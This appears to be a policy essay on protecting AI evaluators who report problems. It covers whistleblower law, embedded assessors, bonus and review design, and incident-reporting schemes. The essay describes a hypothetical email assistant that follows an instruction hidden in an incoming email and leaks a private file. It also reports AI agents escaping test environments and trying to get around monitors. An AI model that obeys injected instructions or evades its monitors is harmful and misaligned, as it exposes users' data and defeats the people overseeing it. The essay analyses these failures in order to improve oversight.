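The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposal would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under a similar standard for decades. The amendment would also cover contractors.

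Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The employee would have a much stronger case for protection under the proposed standard, because the danger involved a specific model and kind of attack. Someone with only a general sense that a launch was rushed would probably still lack protection.

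Congress has moved slowly. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for developers. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The defence bill was still before Congress in early December.

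On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies committed to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These measures are voluntary, so an employee who suffers for talking to an auditor probably couldn't use the accord in court.

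### Assessors with a pass to the building

The push for embedded assessors began with an essay Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from inside the company, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. California passed two laws that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

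Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own staff, and the company compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

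OpenAI's four assessors each have an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A limited scope can matter a great deal. For example, the Hugging Face investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

An evaluator who told an assessor about the six runs might have no legal protection, because SB 53 covers reports only to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues who also handle safety risks and have the power to investigate or fix the problem. An assessor from METR is none of these. An evaluator who wants legal protection should also tell someone on that list, and otherwise has to rely on the company's promise of protection. After the dismissals, OpenAI staff have good reason to want that promise in writing.

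### What METR found at Anthropic

The arrangement at Anthropic soon led to a public disagreement. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

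This finding doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic was afraid or misreported progress upward. The report may reflect older data, a different measure of progress, or a sincere difference in judgment about the evidence. Progress may also have sped up between August and October. To find out whether an intermediary softened the numbers, someone would have to compare the published estimate with what researchers told the report's writers.

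The redactions make the disagreement hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but redactions that remove the best evidence are "narrow" only in a limited sense. METR could still publish its conclusion and tell readers that important evidence was missing.

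Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

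## Designing an AI review chain that rewards honest reports

An AI company can make honest reports less risky for its staff without waiting for clearer laws, because it sets their bonuses and decides who sees the test results.

### Five days before the launch

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release an email assistant on a Tuesday. On the Thursday before, an evaluator finds that in 4 of 150 test runs the assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in an incoming email and sent a private file to a stranger. Fixing this and testing again would take three weeks, and everyone on the project, including the evaluator, gets a bonus only if the launch is on time. The evaluator also realises that the assistant passed an earlier round of the same test only because the evaluator had left on a filter that the finished product won't have.

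In an ordinary chain, the evaluator tells the team lead about "a few odd results" and suggests repeating the test. The lead schedules the repeat for the week after the launch. The summary for the product manager correctly states that the assistant passed the test in the earlier round, and the executives approve the launch on Monday.

The concealment inequality shows why the evaluator was so vague. In units of $1,000, an honest report costs the evaluator the bonus of 20, perhaps 10 for the mistake with the filter, and 10 in goodwill from a product team that rates the evaluator's work, so the penalty for the miss, T, is 40. If the extra penalty for lying, L, is 60 and the chance of discovery, q, is 20%, hiding the result costs 0.2 × (40 + 60) = 20 on average, half as much as reporting it.

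### Lowering the cost of an honest report

The company could pay the same bonus whether the assistant launches on Tuesday or three weeks later, and keep launch dates out of promotion decisions. This lowers T to 20, so the evaluator now does better by hiding the result only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. At 20%, hiding it is still slightly better for the evaluator. Staff who own shares also lose money if a delay hurts the company.

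The case for this measure rests mostly on theory. In Schweitzer's word game, students with a goal seemed to lie more even when they earned no money for meeting it. A company that drops the bonus but still counts down the days on an office screen may therefore gain less than expected. Kroll and colleagues would go further and reward "curmudgeons", their term for people critical to a fault.

A no-fault period would let the evaluator admit the mistake with the filter. Staff might get 72 hours after noticing their own error to report it, and the company would promise not to count it against them. The promise would exclude recklessness and deliberate concealment, and people outside the project would judge doubtful cases. Based on Tirole's model, it should also cover the lead and the engineers. The 10 units for the mistake move from T to L, because the evaluator now incurs them only after hiding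 the mistake and getting caught. With T at 10 and L at 70, concealment is the better choice only below 12.5%, so the evaluator does better by being honest.

The support for no-fault periods comes from an analogy with aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems pursue both learning and punishment, because the two aims often require opposite designs. A company should therefore keep its no-fault reports away from the people who run disciplinary cases, but it can't stop a court from demanding them. In a survey the paper cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

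The company can also have a central office pick the evaluator for each launch, by lot if several people have the skills, and pay them from its own budget. The product team may still be annoyed, but it no longer rates the evaluator's work, so the evaluator's loss of goodwill might be 4 instead of 10. This measure has some of the best evidence, from the pollution audits in Gujarat. Based on their study of accidents, Barkett and colleagues likewise recommend that safety staff report through managers who are insulated from launch dates. In a small team, though, only two people may understand a test, and drawing lots between them changes little. Outside evaluators may hope for a job at the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

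### Making a bad result harder to hide

The testing system could send the raw results and a list of every planned test to the team lead and a reviewer outside the product team at the same time. The evaluator could comment on an odd prompt but couldn't withhold the results. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese air monitors, which sent their readings automatically.

The company has to authorise the second recipient in advance. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, so an evaluator who sent the logs to a helpful outsider could get into trouble.

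Back-checks need enough runs to find a rare fault. The assistant leaked a file in about 2.7% of runs, so a quick repeat with 30 runs has only a 56% chance of showing the fault, while a full repeat with 150 runs has a 98% chance. If an independent team fully repeats one test in five, and nobody knows beforehand which one, the evaluator's chance of being found out rises from 20% to about 36%. If the second recipient also has a 50% chance of noticing the four runs with leaks, the evaluator's chance of being found out rises to 68%.

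In the table, each row keeps the measures from the rows above it.

| Measure added | T (cost of honesty) | L | q | Concealment pays if q is below | Average cost of hiding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 60 | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Pay that ignores the launch date | 20 | 60 | 20% | 25% | 16 |
| No-fault period | 10 | 70 | 20% | 12.5% | 16 |
| Independent evaluators | 4 | 70 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
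| Back-checks | 4 | 70 | 36% | 5% | 27 |
| Second recipient | 4 | 70 | 68% | 5% | 50 |

The last two measures aren't strictly necessary for the evaluator. They matter more for the product manager, who promised the date to the executives and will be embarrassed whatever the bonus rules are. If the manager's T is still 50 and L is 70, hiding the result is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below 42%, so the manager would hide it at 20% but not at 68%.

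### Getting an answer before Tuesday

An honest report can still go unread over the weekend. To prevent this, the company could require one named person to answer it in writing by five o'clock on Friday, giving reasons for launching, fixing the fault or testing further. The launch would wait until that person answered. Barkett and colleagues also want written answers to safety objections, and a way to escalate those objections without going through managers under pressure to launch. A deadline doesn't directly change T, L or q, and the argument that people have more reason to speak up if somebody has to reply is untested.

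Published safety policies are often unclear about who is responsible for pausing or restricting a model, or for reporting incidents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined policies from several AI developers to represent a typical company, and found nobody named for any of these tasks. One named role could expand a model's deployment before an audit, but no role had the matching power to reduce it. Companies may well have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly.

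Stopping a model can take much longer than noticing the problem. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Fortune report about an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training by hand until two and a half hours later. Giving someone clear authority to halt a run could shorten such a delay.

In the invented company, the evaluator or the outside reviewer could pause a launch for 48 hours without proving the fault is serious. Executives could lift the pause early only if they signed a statement of their reasons. This rule follows Barkett and colleagues, who draw on past accidents to advise separating the authority to halt from the authority to ship.

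Under these rules, the reviewer sees the four runs on Thursday afternoon and pauses the launch. The evaluator reports the mistake with the filter on Friday and keeps the bonus. The chief executive may still launch on Tuesday, but will know about the leaked files.

### Planting faults to see how many arrive

A company can measure how well its review chain works by planting faults for staff to report. With permission from someone above the product team, a small team slips invented bad results into the test data or gives evaluators a copy of the model altered to misbehave. The small team then tracks how far up the chain the problems are reported, and reveals the fakes before anyone makes a real launch decision.

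Planting faults distinguishes missed problems from unreported ones better than most other methods. Suppose the team plants 20 faults in a year. The evaluators' working notes mention 16 of them, and 12 reach the outside reviewer. The evaluators missed four, which calls for better tests. They noticed another four that never reached the reviewer, and the company can ask them why.

The planted faults also help to estimate how many real ones never reach the reviewer. If 30 real faults reached the reviewer that year, and real faults get through at the same 60% rate as planted ones, there were about 50 in total. But with only 20 planted faults, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, which would put the total between 38 and 75. Real faults may also be harder to spot than invented ones, or more frightening to report.

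Airports use a similar method when they show baggage screeners X-ray images of fake weapons. Screeners have no launch to protect, so their example is better evidence that planted faults test whether staff notice problems than whether they dare to report them. Evaluators who have been fooled twice may also assume the next alarming result is a drill. Staff should report suspected fakes as they would any other problem, and nobody should lose pay for missing a planted fault.

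### Which measures have the best evidence

| Measure | What it changes | Basis | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evaluators | T | Experiment | Pollution audits in Gujarat |
| Back-checks | q | Experiment | The same audits, which did not isolate their effect |
| No-fault period | T and L | Analogy | Aviation reporting |
| Two recipients | q | Analogy | Automatic air monitors in China |
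| Planted faults | Measure losses along the chain | Analogy | Fake weapons in airport screening |
| Pay that ignores the launch date | T | Argument | Theory and weak laboratory evidence |
| Authority to pause | Speed of action | Argument | Late stops in past incidents |
| Named person and deadline | Chance of a reply | Argument | Warnings that nobody acted on |

Even the two measures at the top of the table have experimental support only from outside AI. A measure near the bottom may still be worth trying first because some are much easier to adopt. Naming a person and a deadline takes almost no money or effort, while independent evaluators need a new office and a budget.

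### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

Most published proposals deal with a later step, when a company reports an incident to a government or a public database. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that other fields typically require businesses to report harmful events and let users do so voluntarily. California's SB 53 then took much the same approach to AI, requiring developers to report incidents and giving the public a way to report them too.

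*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main schemes for reporting AI incidents. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. It covers only harm that has happened, so the email assistant's leaks in testing would not count. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed requiring reports of all incidents, including near misses. Sidhu and colleagues add their own reporting template.

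Several other proposals from 2026 concern the details:

- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would extend the EU duty to all types of incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.
- *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests following the EU's aviation rules, which combine a duty to report with just culture and the removal of names.
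- *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, and audits the forms that organisations such as OpenAI and Mozilla already offer.

Governments have tried reporting duties more than protections for those who report. In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 27 provisions in other jurisdictions that required or recommended some form of incident reporting, and 78 cases where a rule was missing. A rule may also go unused, so it is useful that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether a government has published records of specific incidents it received or handled.

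Near-miss reporting is further behind, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. Some evaluators do disclose their own incidents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 actions by two models during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But the institute had no product to launch, so it had less reason than a developer to keep incidents quiet.

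A voluntary scheme may attract few companies. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railways had joined the close-call system by 2022, and that some of those later left because they thought it didn't work. AI developers also have almost no unions to help run one.

Mandatory reporting rules can have loopholes. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI rule that exempted "contained" incidents could fail similarly, since the company would decide what counted as contained.

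### Secrets, delays and targets

*Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting. It recommends replacing free text with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only totals or redacted figures and giving the full data to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The risk is smaller inside the company because the second recipient can be an employee who already has access.

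Wei and Heim point out that companies may also write less down if they fear a court will read it. The raw logs help here because the testing system keeps them whether or not anyone wants a record.

Staff will sometimes delay launches for no good reason. If they pause five of a company's 20 launches a year for two days each, and four of those pauses are unnecessary, the company wastes eight days. That seems tolerable next to one leak of customers' files, but a product manager whose competitor launches on the same day may disagree. The 48-hour limit helps, because an executive must decide on any longer delay.

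The number of reports can become a target too. The AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a public leaderboard, which makes sense for volunteers but would be risky for employees who want a promotion. The share of planted faults that reach the reviewer is a better measure, since nobody can raise it by filing trivial reports. If managers' pay depended on it, though, they would soon try to find out which faults were planted.

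### Tens of thousands of incidents

A company that gets all the reports it asked for may have too many to read. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping test environments or trying to get around monitors. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one such test, which a model could not solve without escaping, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

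The number of incidents is large partly because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If 5% of 400,000 runs have a problem, there are 20,000 incidents. Near misses add to the total. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that they are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Suppose a company has 30,000 incidents to review. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. At three hours each, it takes about 50 people working for a year. So the first reading has to be quick, and most incidents can't get a second one.

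The company can make this safer by grouping incidents with the same cause and separating provoked misbehaviour from the rest. It can also check a random sample of the reports it has set aside. If 1% of them are serious, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Any report that affects a launch within the next week should go to the front of the queue. Otherwise, the evaluator's four runs could wait behind thousands of older incidents until the assistant is on sale.

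AI models can do some of the sorting of incident reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared how eight language models and expert reviewers classified such reports. A company should run the same kind of comparison on its own reports before it lets a model decide which ones people never see.

Heavy volume can also weaken the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, while exceptions accumulate and reviewers have more code to read. Each decision looks reasonable by itself. This is a plausible danger that they inferred from public documents, not one they observed.

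### What monitors still miss

Automatic logs and AI monitors reduce a company's reliance on reports from frightened staff. A log records the four runs regardless of how the evaluator feels about the launch, and an AI monitor doesn't risk losing a bonus by reporting a problem.

But people still find many of the problems. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. This may be partly because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so better monitors could narrow the gap. Users often reported invalid outputs from the models. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors detected, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported.

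Someone also has to be honest about the monitors and tests themselves. In the invented case, the log of the earlier round correctly showed that the filter was on, but only the evaluator knew that it should have been off.

### A shorter version for hospitals and offices

A hospital, city agency or small firm that only uses AI can't run a lottery of evaluators, but it can adopt most of the other measures cheaply. In the earlier example of the note-writing tool that put a wrong drug into a patient's record, the hospital could do the following:

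1. Put a short form inside the tool that goes to the head of department and to a safety officer elsewhere in the hospital at the same time.
2. Promise not to punish staff who report within three days that they overlooked an error by the tool, with the usual exceptions.
3. Stop judging the head of department by the hours the tool saves.
4. Have someone from another department compare 20 random notes a week with what the doctor and patient actually said.
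5. Name one person who must answer each report within two days and who may switch the tool off.

If 3% of notes contain a serious error, one week's check of 20 notes has a 46% chance of finding at least one, and four weeks of checks have a 91% chance. An office with few notes could check every note in the first month and fewer after that. Planting errors in a real patient's record is too dangerous, but staff could practise on invented patients in a training system.

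The named person needn't be a specialist, although at the National Academies workshop Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that any organisation using potentially harmful AI should have a chief AI officer. David Bates hoped that automated detection would one day find harm that staff don't report, but until then a hospital depends heavily on nurses to report harm.

The clinic should also keep its own record of each error. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers offer no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always ask what went wrong. The clinic's contract can fix part of this by requiring the supplier to accept reports and answer them by a set date. In a clinic with four nurses, everyone will guess who filed a report, so the promise not to punish matters more there than anonymity.
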